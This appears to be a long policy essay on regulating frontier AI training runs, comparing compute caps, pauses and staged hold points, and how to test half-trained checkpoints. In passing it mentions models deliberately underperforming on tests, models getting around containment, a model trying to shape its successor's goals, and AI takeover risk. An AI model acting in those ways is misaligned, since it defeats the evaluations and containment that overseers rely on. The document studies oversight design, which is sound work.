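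The Commission can now fine companies or cut off their access to the EU market, according to WSOC-TV's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, some about security and independent evaluations, and that it can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate. The safety questions went to about ten companies. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said advanced models were getting harder to assess and that the work needed expertise and enough time. A training run can continue while the company prepares its answers.

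## The case for fixed limits or a pause instead of case-by-case approval

If advanced models are getting harder to assess, as Virkkunen says, one response is to stop relying on the assessments. Supporters of fixed limits would regulate things an inspector can count, such as the operations in a training run or the months since a model finished training, so that nobody has to decide whether a half-trained model is safe. Some supporters also want a pause, which would allow no new frontier training.

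### A ban above 10^24 operations

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty is meant to delay superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, for decades if necessary.

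The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Developers could train existing models for at most 10^23 more operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need permission.

The example run would use about 310 times the limit of 10^24 operations. Its cluster would reach that limit in just under seven hours, after about $1.7 million of accelerator time, so a first hold at 10^26 operations would come at 100 times the permitted compute. Even Olmo 3's main pretraining phase would have slightly exceeded the limit.

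Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a limit below the strongest models of 2025. They argue that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, that setting the limit too high could be catastrophic, and that better algorithms will get more out of the same compute. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

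Testing during training, which supporters of staged approval would rely on, can find a dangerous model only once it exists. Scher and colleagues want to stop before then, because once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train it. They also argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If so, a reviewing body could identify a problem at a hold point and still not know how to fix it.

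Below the ban's threshold, however, the treaty resembles staged approval. The developer must disclose its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing before it starts. A technical agency can then ask for checkpoints and pause any run that shows worrying capabilities or behavior. This amounts to a hold point at the start, then witness points and a capability-triggered hold. The treaty therefore relies on reviewers' judgement for small models, where mistakes should do less harm.

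### Limits on compute, age and risk

Staged approval has more in common with the proposals in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group offers four options for American law and would generally start with the simplest.

The first is a temporary pause. The government could require companies to use their compute only for inference (running finished models) for outside customers, and to leave any other chips idle. Companies could still prepare training data for later, so the group sees this as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

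The second option sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. If a developer owned only the 100,000 accelerators in the example run, it could train on 5,000 of them, and the 90-day run would take almost five years. But a developer with two million accelerators could finish the run in 90 days using its 5 percent. The shares would therefore have to change as companies bought more chips, and the AI Futures Project wants the government to adjust them based on measurements of what the models can do.

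Auditors often can't tell whether research will make models safer or just more capable, so under the publication requirement they would mainly check that the company had published its code and results. A company that used this compute to improve its own models would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its rivals, because it had to publish. The group suggests starting at about 5 percent, which would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

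A third option would bar companies from using a model for AI research until some minimum time, perhaps nine months, after its training ended. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days. With a nine-month wait, at most 1.3 generations of models a year could build on one another. This rule would not stop any training run, and auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

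The last option is a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The government might set the maximum at 1 percent a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 17 months, the combined risk would be about 40 percent (1 − 0.99⁵¹). The AI Futures Project calls its 1 percent threshold "enormously high", but uses it in an example where developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of an AI takeover.

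The risk ceiling is the closest of the four to case-by-case approval, and the group thinks it would be the best if done well. Fixed shares of compute gain most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time is more useful later, when the dangers are greater and models can help with safety research. A risk ceiling also rewards specific precautions. If a company catches a model trying to shape its successor's goals, the company should withdraw the model until it has a remedy, because training more slowly would not be enough.

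Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and the AI Futures Project thinks it is hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure. A hostile government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and the company could not easily prove bias. Compute shares apply equally to every frontier company, and an official who ignores a violation is easier to catch. The group also worries that a badly run risk assessment system could displace rules that are harder to game.

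This objection is milder than Scher and colleagues'. It implies that governments should start with countable limits and move to approval as their assessors become more competent and independent.

### Who raises the ceiling in *AI 2040*

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project described what it thinks the United States should do, year by year, in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect, and they temporarily stop training new models.

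Training then resumes under a capability ceiling. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes both countries raising the ceiling at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. They then plan to spend about ten years using these models to work on alignment before allowing anything more capable.

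The plan is less clear about who approves each step. Rodriguez and Cox report that each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator. Companies would have to publish their research so that outsiders could spot dangerous methods. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* describes regulators as setting "a low floor" by banning the most obviously dangerous practices.

If regulators in different countries disagree, the dispute goes to their leaders. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress towards models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, while American ones want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

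*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of bargaining. It argues that governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how disputes would be settled, and that a procedure that suited one side would probably not suit the other. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal, but that even muddling through with open research would improve on the present situation. That may be true, but someone must decide whether a training run at a hold point can continue, and the scenario has no procedure for deciding when the two countries disagree.

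The critique also warns that governments could read almost everything people do with AI, and argues that China is unlikely to feel far enough behind to want a deal. Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, compares the plan to central planning and thinks it gives states too much power. The plan's proposers answer that the American government can already look inside data centres, and that open research would let the public see more of what officials see.

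A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raises a more practical problem, which is that a regulator may act too slowly. In the commenter's hypothetical example, an American agency has 200 staff, and an Indian company publishes a paper about a training dataset that seems to make its model subtly smarter. The paper is too vague for outsiders to reconstruct the work fully, but other companies have probably copied the method by the time the agency has started talks with India. A month later, evidence arrives that the method may make models more deceptive, but the president is busy with other disputes. Khan has a similar worry about CAISI's capacity. The commenter would rather have governments control chips and chip factories, which are physical objects.

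### Safe runs, better algorithms and spare chips

Fixed limits stop safe runs along with dangerous ones. Suppose developers want to do 100 runs above a cap, five of which would be dangerous, and reviewers would catch four of those five. Case-by-case approval would let one dangerous run through, while a cap would stop all five but also the 95 safe ones. Leaving aside false alarms and the cost of reviews, the cap is better only if one dangerous run would do more harm than 95 safe ones would do good.

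Fixed limits or a pause will be an easy choice for anyone who thinks a dangerous run could end in human extinction. Others think there are no such runs to stop. Zvi writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the loudest objection to the plan is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so nobody should sacrifice much to delay it. If these critics are right, hold points do less harm than fixed limits or a pause, because a safe run loses only days or weeks and then continues.

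A cap also weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. The table applies this estimate to a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today. The last column gives the training time on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored.

| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
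|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

At this rate, a run that complied with the ban could match the example run in a little over five years. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

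Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and allow monitored runs to use only methods on an approved list. They expect inspectors could check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, because probably no more than tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But officials would have to decide which ideas are dangerous before anyone has tried them at scale. This may well be harder than judging a checkpoint, which they can test.

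The third problem is that compute keeps accumulating while an agreement holds, so AI could advance much faster if the agreement fails. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that *AI 2040* holds back software while the world's stock of compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He uses the plan's own estimate that ten times more compute makes recursive self-improvement about five times faster. It would then be 25 times faster (5²) after a collapse in 2033 and about 600 times faster (5⁴) after a collapse in 2040. A process that would have taken a year could take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

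The plan would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival country could destroy them if the deal broke down. Davidson doubts that the rival would do so. If the United States cheated, China would have to give up its own data centres to destroy the American ones, and might still lose the race that followed. He leans towards limiting the number of chips first and letting software improve slowly, because governments can add chips later but would find it very hard to persuade anyone to destroy them. He admits that this has drawbacks, because larger models may be easier to monitor and software is easier for a secret project to steal.

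The treaty leaves chips in place too. If the treaty collapsed, a developer with the example run's cluster could finish the run 90 days later. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using existing models, and rely on monitoring and enforcement to deter cheating. They note that if the chips and their supply chain were gone, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. A hold point leaves a cluster ready to train only for the length of a review, which lets far less spare capacity build up.

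The longer a limit has to last, the more chance it has to fail. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and that the START nuclear arms treaties held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. If the United States paused alone, China would catch up even sooner. The AI Futures Project expects this to take about a year, while Scher and colleagues say six months.

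### Where caps and hold points could work together

A cap could set the largest run that anyone may attempt, with hold points at lower levels. If the cap were 4 × 10^26 operations, the example run could go ahead in stages, but no company could persuade a reviewer to approve a run ten times larger. Governments could raise the cap for the whole industry only after several runs had cleared their final holds and the models had behaved well in closely watched internal use.

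The rules on compute could also stop a developer from training another model while it waits for clearance. The licence could require the developer to use its accelerators only for outside customers until the hold ends, and auditors or network taps could check that it complies. The developer would earn some money during the hold but could not use the time to get ahead. A minimum age for models used in AI research would keep staff from using the held checkpoint to build other models.

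Scher and colleagues would not accept any of this for a run as large as the example. They suggest keeping their ban until alignment researchers have built a record of success over several years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would still have to judge whether that evidence was good enough, but they would have much longer to decide than a reviewer with a cluster sitting idle.

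## Where to place the hold points: fixed intervals or capability triggers

A licence with hold points must specify what triggers them. The trigger could be an amount of compute or a date, a score on a test of some dangerous ability, or a gap between a result and the developer's forecast. Everyone can plan around a fixed amount of compute, and a developer can't avoid that hold by doing badly on a test, but the amount of compute doesn't show what the model can do. Triggers based on scores or forecasts take the model's abilities into account, provided that the tests work.

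### The first company rules

The first safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all scheduled tests by multiples of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a method gets twice as much out of each operation, the compute used with it counts double.

Anthropic's original policy, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, "including if this occurs mid-training", and every three months to keep up with better fine-tuning. OpenAI's draft framework promised tests at every doubling during a training run. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi preferred this commitment to Anthropic's. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning.

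These rules governed testing, and training could continue during the tests. In staged-approval terms, they created witness points, though a bad enough result could lead the company to stop training.

The companies have since moved to other schedules. Anthropic's second version, in October 2024, kept the factor of 4 but put a quick check first. A full assessment followed only if effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of fine-tuning improvements had built up. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the company promised the quick checks only "routinely", with no deadline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now schedules a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis within 30 days if the company finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analysed publicly.

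Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, with some exceptions for low-risk trials. After a post-training run ends, the company also checks various checkpoints for meaningful new capabilities. OpenAI replaced its draft in April 2025, and by November 2026 it was holding safety reviews between research, internal use and release.

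In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led Anthropic's latest rewrite of the policy welcomes the end of some old requirements that seemed to distort the company's safety work. That complaint may be fair, but a schedule set in months has its own weakness, because the same interval can cover very different amounts of compute growth. Anthropic's policy gives an illustration in which effective compute grows ninefold a year at a normal pace and 81-fold at double that pace.

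| | Ninefold a year | 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute over six months | 3 times | 9 times |
| Time until a fourfold increase | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |

A six-month schedule is stricter than the old factor of 4 at the normal pace, but much looser if the pace doubles. Anthropic's policy treats such a doubling as a danger in itself.

### Multiples and equal intervals within one run

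Multiples of compute are useful for comparing one model with the next, because a model's average error tends to fall by a similar proportion each time compute grows by the same factor. They work badly for placing hold points within a single run, because the run uses most of its compute after reaching the last multiple.

Suppose a run uses C operations in total and its holds come at each r-fold increase, counting back from the end. The last hold before the end then falls at C/r, and the share of the run that follows it is

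1 − 1/r

With r = 4, the last hold in the example run falls on day 22.5, and the remaining 75 percent of the compute is used without further review until training ends. With r = 2, the last hold falls on day 45, with half the compute remaining. The table compares the last three holds under each rule with three equally spaced holds.

| Rule | Last three holds | Longest stretch without a hold |
|---|---|---|
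| Every sixfold increase | Days 0.4, 2.5 and 15 | 75 days (83%) |
| Every fourfold increase | Days 1.4, 5.6 and 22.5 | 67.5 days (75%) |
| Every doubling | Days 11.3, 22.5 and 45 | 45 days (50%) |
| Equal intervals | Days 22.5, 45 and 67.5 | 22.5 days (25%) |

Counting forward from an earlier model's compute gives different dates and can leave a run with no holds. If the developer's previous model used 10^26 operations, the example run is only 3.1 times as large, so a factor of 4 or 6 would require no test before the run ends. A factor of 2 would require one test, on day 58.

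Using effective compute makes this harder to police. The example run reaches a fourfold increase on day 77 if better algorithms make each operation worth 1.5 of the old ones, but never reaches it if each is worth only 1.2. The developer is best placed to estimate that ratio but has an incentive to estimate it low. A licence should therefore measure compute in raw operations, which an inspector can check more easily, and deal with better algorithms through tests.

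A smaller multiple would shorten the stretch after the last hold but add many holds early in the run. To leave no more than 10 percent of the run after the last hold, r would have to be about 1.11, which would put 21 holds after day 9. Equal spacing would meet the same limit with nine holds in the whole run.

Equal intervals also have a weakness late in the run. The model changes a good deal between day 67.5 and day 90 because mid-training and reinforcement learning happen around then. Compute grows by only a third in that period, which would probably not change the model much if the developer were still doing ordinary pretraining. An equally spaced hold could easily fall in the middle of one of these stages, when a test would be a poor guide to the model before or after it. Holds at the boundaries between stages avoid this problem, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind now put their own reviews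 at roughly those points.

Compute is usually a better measure than time for fixed holds during pretraining. Under a rule that sets a hold every 20 days, a developer could double its cluster and get 40 days' worth of training between holds. During post-training, time may be the better measure. Anthropic's second policy measured fine-tuning progress in months because, according to the text METR quotes, Anthropic had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning improvements.

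### Setting a warning level below the danger level

With a score trigger, evaluators test the model often during training, and the run stops if the score reaches a set level. That level has to be lower than the one people are worried about. thezvi made this point about OpenAI's draft framework, under which the company would stop developing a model that had reached the Critical level. By then OpenAI would already have a critically dangerous model. According to METR's excerpt, the draft also covered models that OpenAI forecast would reach that level, but this only helps if the forecast is right.

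Under its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind planned early-warning tests that a model would trigger while still at least a sixfold increase in compute, or three months of fine-tuning, short of the dangerous level. This margin equaled the gap between tests, so a model that had not triggered the warning at one test should still be below that level at the next.

The same reasoning gives a warning level for a run measured in days. Call the danger level T, the fastest plausible growth in the score g points a day, the time between tests d days, and the delay between taking a test and stopping the run l days. In the worst case, the model scores just below the warning level W at one test and nobody acts. The next test comes d days later, and training goes on for another l days while evaluators mark it. By then the score could be as high as W + g(d + l). To keep that from passing T, the warning level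 must be

W = T − g(d + l)

Suppose the danger level is 50 percent on a hacking test, the score can rise by up to 1 point a day, tests run every 7 days and results take 3 days. The warning level is then 50 − 1 × (7 + 3) = 40 percent. A model that scores 39.9 on day 30 could reach 46.9 by the next test on day 37 and 49.9 when the result comes in on day 40. If the licence had set the trigger at 50 instead, the score could have reached almost 60 before anyone stopped the run.

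| Change to the example | Warning level |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Training stops while evaluators mark each test | 43% |
| Daily tests, results the next day | 48% |
| Tests every 30 days | 17% |
| Score can grow by 2 points a day | 30% |

A low warning level stops more harmless runs. For example, a warning level of 40 percent would stop a model that would have levelled off at 45 percent, below the danger level. Frequent tests with quick results allow a higher warning level, so developers that want fewer false alarms have a reason to pay for faster testing.

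The formula fails if ability jumps. Suppose the model scores 35 on day 28, the developer adds a large batch of security data the next day, and the score reaches 55 on day 30. The test on day 35 would detect the jump, but the result would arrive on day 38, eight days after the model became dangerous by this measure.

To allow for a possible jump of J points, the warning level has to drop by another J points. A 20-point allowance lowers it from 40 percent to 20 percent. With a 40-point allowance it falls to zero, so every test triggers a hold and the capability trigger becomes a fixed interval of seven days. If the jump were larger than that, holds every seven days would be too infrequent to stop the model before it crossed the line. Test error requires a further allowance.

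Some companies have avoided fixing a danger level in advance. METR quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, under which Anthropic would compare a model in pretraining with an existing one that already needed stronger security. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. Magic, a company that builds coding models, used an easy general test to decide when to introduce more demanding ones. If a model scored over 50 percent on a public coding benchmark at the end of a run, Magic would adopt a full set of dangerous-capability tests before much further development. Both rules are easier to write than a danger level for hacking, but the first needs a suitable earlier model for comparison, and the benchmark score in the second may be a poor measure of danger.

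Score triggers also give developers a target to stay under. In comments on OpenAI's draft, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, described how a developer whose model reaches a threshold could go back to the last checkpoint, change the data a little and train again until the model scores just below it. Doing this for several abilities at once could produce a model just under every threshold, which SaferAI suspects may be more dangerous than one over a single threshold. Repeated attempts could also favour models that do worse in tests than in real use. A fixed hold gives developers much less reason to retrain for a lower score, because it comes at the same point whatever the score.

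### Stopping for a surprise

The third trigger is a departure from the forecast, as with the tolerance ranges in *Certified Safe*. It can fire long before a score gets near the warning level, and it can also fire when a score is too low, which a score trigger would ignore. A model that suddenly does much worse than expected on a hacking test may have lost the ability, but the test may also be broken, or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

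The forecast trigger is not enough on its own. A run that climbs to 60 percent exactly as the developer predicted would not set it off, even though the run has passed the danger level.

I think the most useful forecast to check is g, the growth rate behind the warning level. If the licence assumes that the score rises by no more than 1 point a day and it rises by 12 in a week, the warning level of 40 is wrong, whatever the current score. Google DeepMind reserves the right to correct for this by testing more often or adjusting its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that its safety margin is no longer adequate. A licence could require this correction and stop the run until the reviewing body has agreed a new level.

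Surprises also include events that no capability test measures. A configuration error led to OpenAI's September pause, which ended on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The model involved may have scored exactly as forecast, but OpenAI had misjudged the strength of its containment.

### How predictable capability is

The choice between fixed intervals and capability triggers depends largely on how well anyone can predict a model's abilities during training. If scores rise smoothly, light tests and a warning level would be enough, and fixed holds would mostly waste time. If abilities appear suddenly, a score below the warning level is falsely reassuring.

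SaferAI's comments include an older example of sudden change. In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Testing at every fourfold increase is guaranteed to include only one test during such a rise, while testing at every doubling includes at least two. SaferAI inferred that some other ability might change the risk over a threefold increase or less. Testing at every fourfold increase could miss a threefold rise entirely, but testing at every doubling would include at least one test. In-context learning is a single example of a general ability in models far weaker than today's, so it shows that fast changes can happen but not how often dangerous ones do.

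OpenAI's August 2026 warning about Astra offers some support for each side. Supporters of score triggers can point out that it came early enough for the company to change its training plans, even though it rested only on "preliminary evidence" (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Yet OpenAI could say only that the model might already have reached the Critical level, and a warning level is supposed to give notice before a model gets there.

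The companies do not claim to predict much. Anthropic says in its 2026 policy that it cannot yet give very specific details in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI says its safety cases are hard to make rigorous because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability." Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis.

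These are judgements by companies that have reasons to keep their rules flexible. They do not measure how far scores were from forecasts, so a regulator could not use them to choose g or J. The regulator would need developers' forecasts and actual results for each checkpoint, preferably from several runs and several companies. A licence could require developers to file both, even at checkpoints where training does not pause. Until that record exists, any value for g is a guess, and the plan must include a way to detect quickly that it is wrong.

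### What counts as one run

Every trigger depends on knowing which training belongs to the run. Otherwise, a developer that has cleared its last hold could keep improving the model and call the extra training something else.

Reinforcement learning is the most common case. Suppose the example run has used 3.1 × 10^26 operations on pretraining, and the developer then uses another 5 percent, about 1.6 × 10^25, on reinforcement learning. A rule based on doublings of compute would miss this, though the extra training might add more hacking ability than the last month of pretraining did. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's first frameworks covered it with a separate time interval for fine-tuning, but a hold before reinforcement learning would cover it more directly.

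Compute is harder to count when a training run branches. A developer can copy a checkpoint, train each copy on different data, and then merge the copies, for example by averaging their weights. If ten copies of a checkpoint at 10^26 operations are each trained for another 2 × 10^25, each branch totals only 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but the merged model draws on 3 × 10^26, nearly as many as the whole example run.

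In distillation, the developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the finished model from the example run is the teacher, a student might need only 10^25 operations of its own to learn much of what the teacher can do. Judged by its own compute, the student would look like the product of a training run one thirty-first as large.

The licence could cover branches and merged models by tracking their ancestry. The compute used to train each ancestor would count once, and conditions on a checkpoint would apply to everything the developer trains from it. This would require reliable records of which model came from which. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed "non-forgeable lineage of models" among its security measures, and its 2026 framework includes a model's provenance among the factors for determining whether a new version has changed enough to need a full assessment.

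For distillation, adding each teacher's compute to the student's total would go too far, because training on other models' text is so common that many small, harmless models would come under the licence. It would be simpler to give the student the same light tests as the teacher and treat the student as part of the run if it scores close to the warning level. Copies that evaluators fine-tune for testing would need an exemption that applies only while they stay in the test environment.

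Some improvements involve no further training. Google DeepMind's first framework covered abilities that a model could gain through "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps. SaferAI expected that, within a year of a model's release, these methods would probably be better than anything the model's evaluators had tried. Clearance should therefore expire, and a licence could set the period at six months. Microsoft's policy, as METR quotes it, calls for repeating the first round of tests at least that often to take account of such progress.

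### A hybrid plan for the example run

Each trigger covers a weakness in the others, so a sensible licence would use all of them. Suppose the example run spends 60 days on pretraining, 10 on mid-training and 20 on reinforcement learning. Days on hold don't count. The danger level is 50 percent on the hacking test, given the security and containment in place at the start.

| Days | Stage | Light tests | Fastest growth assumed | Warning level | At the end |
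|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | Pretraining, to 10^26 operations | Every 7 days, results in 3 | 1 point a day | 40% | Hold point |
| 29–60 | Rest of pretraining | Every 7 days, results in 3 | 1 point a day | 40% | Witness point |
| 60–70 | Mid-training | Every 2 days, results in 1 | 2 points a day | 44% | Hold point |
| 70–90 | Reinforcement learning | Every day, results in 1 | 3 points a day | 44% | Hold point |

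The fixed hold on day 29 gives the reviewing body an early, thorough look at the model even if every light test has come out well, in case those tests are flawed. The end of pretraining is only a witness point, because mid-training starts immediately afterwards and will change the model within days. The hold on day 70 comes before the developer begins training the model to act on its own, and the one on day 90 comes before staff can use the model.

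The licence would also impose a hold if the score reached the warning level, if it rose by more in a week than the assumed growth allows, or if the model got around its containment.

Suppose the first hold passes without trouble, and the model then scores 24 on day 49 and 35 on day 56. The score is still below the warning level of 40, but it rose 11 points in a week, more than the 7 assumed in the licence, so the run stops when the result arrives on day 59. By then the score is probably close to 40. At the new rate of about 1.6 points a day, weekly tests would need a warning level of 34, which the model has already passed. Testing every two days and getting results within one day would allow a warning level of about 45.

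The reviewing body could clear the hold on condition that the developer tests more often, but at 1.6 points a day, that would allow only about three more days of training before the next hold. The developer would do better to strengthen its security or containment first, then ask the reviewing body to raise the danger level to match. The danger level depends on the precautions around the model, so it need not permanently limit what the model can do.

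The plan's main weakness is the number of tests. If each of the 33 light tests wrongly flags a safe model 5 percent of the time, 82 percent of safe runs would get at least one false flag (1 − 0.95³³). The licence could require a second test with new questions before a flag stops the run. If the errors are independent, a safe model then fails both tests 0.25 percent of the time, and only about 8 percent of safe runs would be stopped by mistake. If the second test takes two days during pretraining, l rises from 3 to 5 and the warning level falls from 40 to 38. A second test also gives a dangerous model another chance to pass, so a flag from a containment failure should stop the run at once.

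Reinforcement learning needs continuous monitoring as well as daily tests, because a model that is learning to use tools can do damage between tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of compute. At that rate, monitoring the 20 days of reinforcement learning in the example run would cost $24 million.

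Regulators could reasonably disagree about how many fixed holds to require. The longest stretch between them is 41 days, from day 29 to day 70, when the regulator relies on the light tests to reveal trouble. A regulator that trusted those tests could drop the hold on day 29 and save the developer the wait. If it didn't trust them, it could add a hold at 2 × 10^26 operations, on day 58, which would cut the longest stretch to 29 days.

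## What tests on a half-trained model can show

On day 29 of the example run, evaluators receive a model that is about a third of the way through its training. The reviewing body needs to know whether this checkpoint is dangerous now and what the model could do by the next hold. Testing the raw checkpoint is a poor way to learn either, because a model from the middle of pretraining scores well below what it could after a few days' extra work.

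### Why a raw checkpoint scores too low

Tests on a half-trained model can understate what the finished model will be able to do, and the main technical reason is the learning rate. For most of pretraining the rate stays high, so each batch of text changes the weights a lot, partly in ways that only suit that batch. The weights stay near a good setting but don't settle into it. Scores often jump when developers lower the rate near the end of training, a step known as decay or annealing.

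*Covenant-72B* (2026), a report on a 72-billion-parameter model, gives scores from just before and just after this step, which used about 14 billion of the run's 1.1 trillion tokens, or 1.3 percent. The score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, rose from 62.5 to 67.1, while scores on some easier tests fell by less than a point. If this pattern is general, tests on raw checkpoints understate the harder abilities most, and hacking is probably one of them.

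*EvoLM* (2025) took checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens from a run planned for 160 billion, and compared them with models whose whole training schedule ended at 20 or 40 billion. The checkpoints did consistently worse on both general tasks and maths, although they had been trained on as much text.

A raw checkpoint also can't follow instructions well. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) asked five pretraining checkpoints to reason in a set format before answering. The share of answers in the right format rose from 0 to 68 percent over pretraining. A low score on an early reasoning test may therefore mean only that the model didn't use the right format.

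Finally, evaluators have days to find the prompts and tools that bring out a model's abilities, while users of a released model have months.

### Finishing a copy early

The remedy is to finish a copy of the model ahead of time and test that. At the first hold, it would work like this:

1. Copy the training state and leave the original sealed.
2. On the copy, lower the learning rate to zero over a short stretch of training, preferably on the data planned for mid-training.
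3. Fine-tune the copy to follow instructions and use tools, then add some reinforcement learning on tasks close to the danger in question. Leave out any training to refuse requests, since refusals would hide what the model can do.
4. Test this branch with several kinds of prompt and count the best score.
5. Add an allowance for the training still to come.

Developers already do the first two steps for their own purposes. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Japanese project forked its run, lowered the learning rate on the branch and left the main run free to continue unchanged. Branches of its 8-billion-parameter model ended at 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and each improved quickly once its learning rate began to fall. The project also chose data for its second phase by trying eight mixes on branches from one checkpoint. This was easier than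 a regulator's task because the project only had to find out which mix was best.

The decay in the last of those branches took 100,000 of 3 million steps, or 3.3 percent. For the example run on day 29, a decay of the same share would take about a day on the full cluster and cost $5.8 million. Liu and colleagues found that longer decays kept improving their trial models, so a one-day branch would probably still score too low. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a run that used a fifth of its 25 trillion tokens for decay.

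Nvidia also averaged the weights of several recent checkpoints, which takes less compute than training separate decay branches. The averaged models beat the raw checkpoints by 2 to 4 points over 12 benchmarks. Separate branches could have used about 4 trillion tokens, roughly 16 percent of Nvidia's pretraining compute. ByteDance's *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) compared averaging with a 250-billion-token decay branch on a smaller model, and found the averages better at first and about as good later. Averaging can make results worse early in a run, when the weights are still changing fast. It also doesn't train the model to follow instructions or use tools.

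Averaged checkpoints would suit the weekly light tests in the hybrid plan, and full branches would suit the hold points. The licence would then need a separate warning level for each, because a score of 40 percent from an averaged checkpoint is more worrying than the same score from a full branch.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's general abilities. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on early checkpoints cut scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Evaluators should therefore test the copy before and after fine-tuning. They must also guard the fine-tuned copy at least as carefully as the checkpoint, since a thief could use it straight away.

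### How well a branch predicts the finished model

The closest published trial is *No Second Run* (2026), by SII and Xinxu AI, on a 30-billion-parameter model. The developers lightly fine-tuned 23 checkpoints from one run on the same data and compared each checkpoint's scores before and after. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.80 for 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 for 10 later ones, where 1 would mean that both sets ranked the checkpoints in the same order.

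The raw scores also hid progress. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens they wavered around 65, while the fine-tuned scores rose from 70.5 to 72.9. A regulator watching only the raw scores might have concluded that the model had levelled off. This evidence is limited because the developers fine-tuned each checkpoint only once and used different benchmarks for the two sets of scores. The late checkpoints also scored so close together that chance could have changed the order of some of them.

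Those figures compare two ways of testing the same checkpoint. To judge how far an early branch falls short of a later one, I would compare fine-tuned scores across checkpoints. They rose from 62.2 at about 2.1 trillion tokens to 66.8 at 7 trillion, a gain of 4.6 points while training grew 3.3-fold. At that rate, the 2.4-fold growth in compute between the holds on days 29 and 70 would add only about 3 points. These scores are averages over 13 benchmarks, so a single ability could rise much faster.

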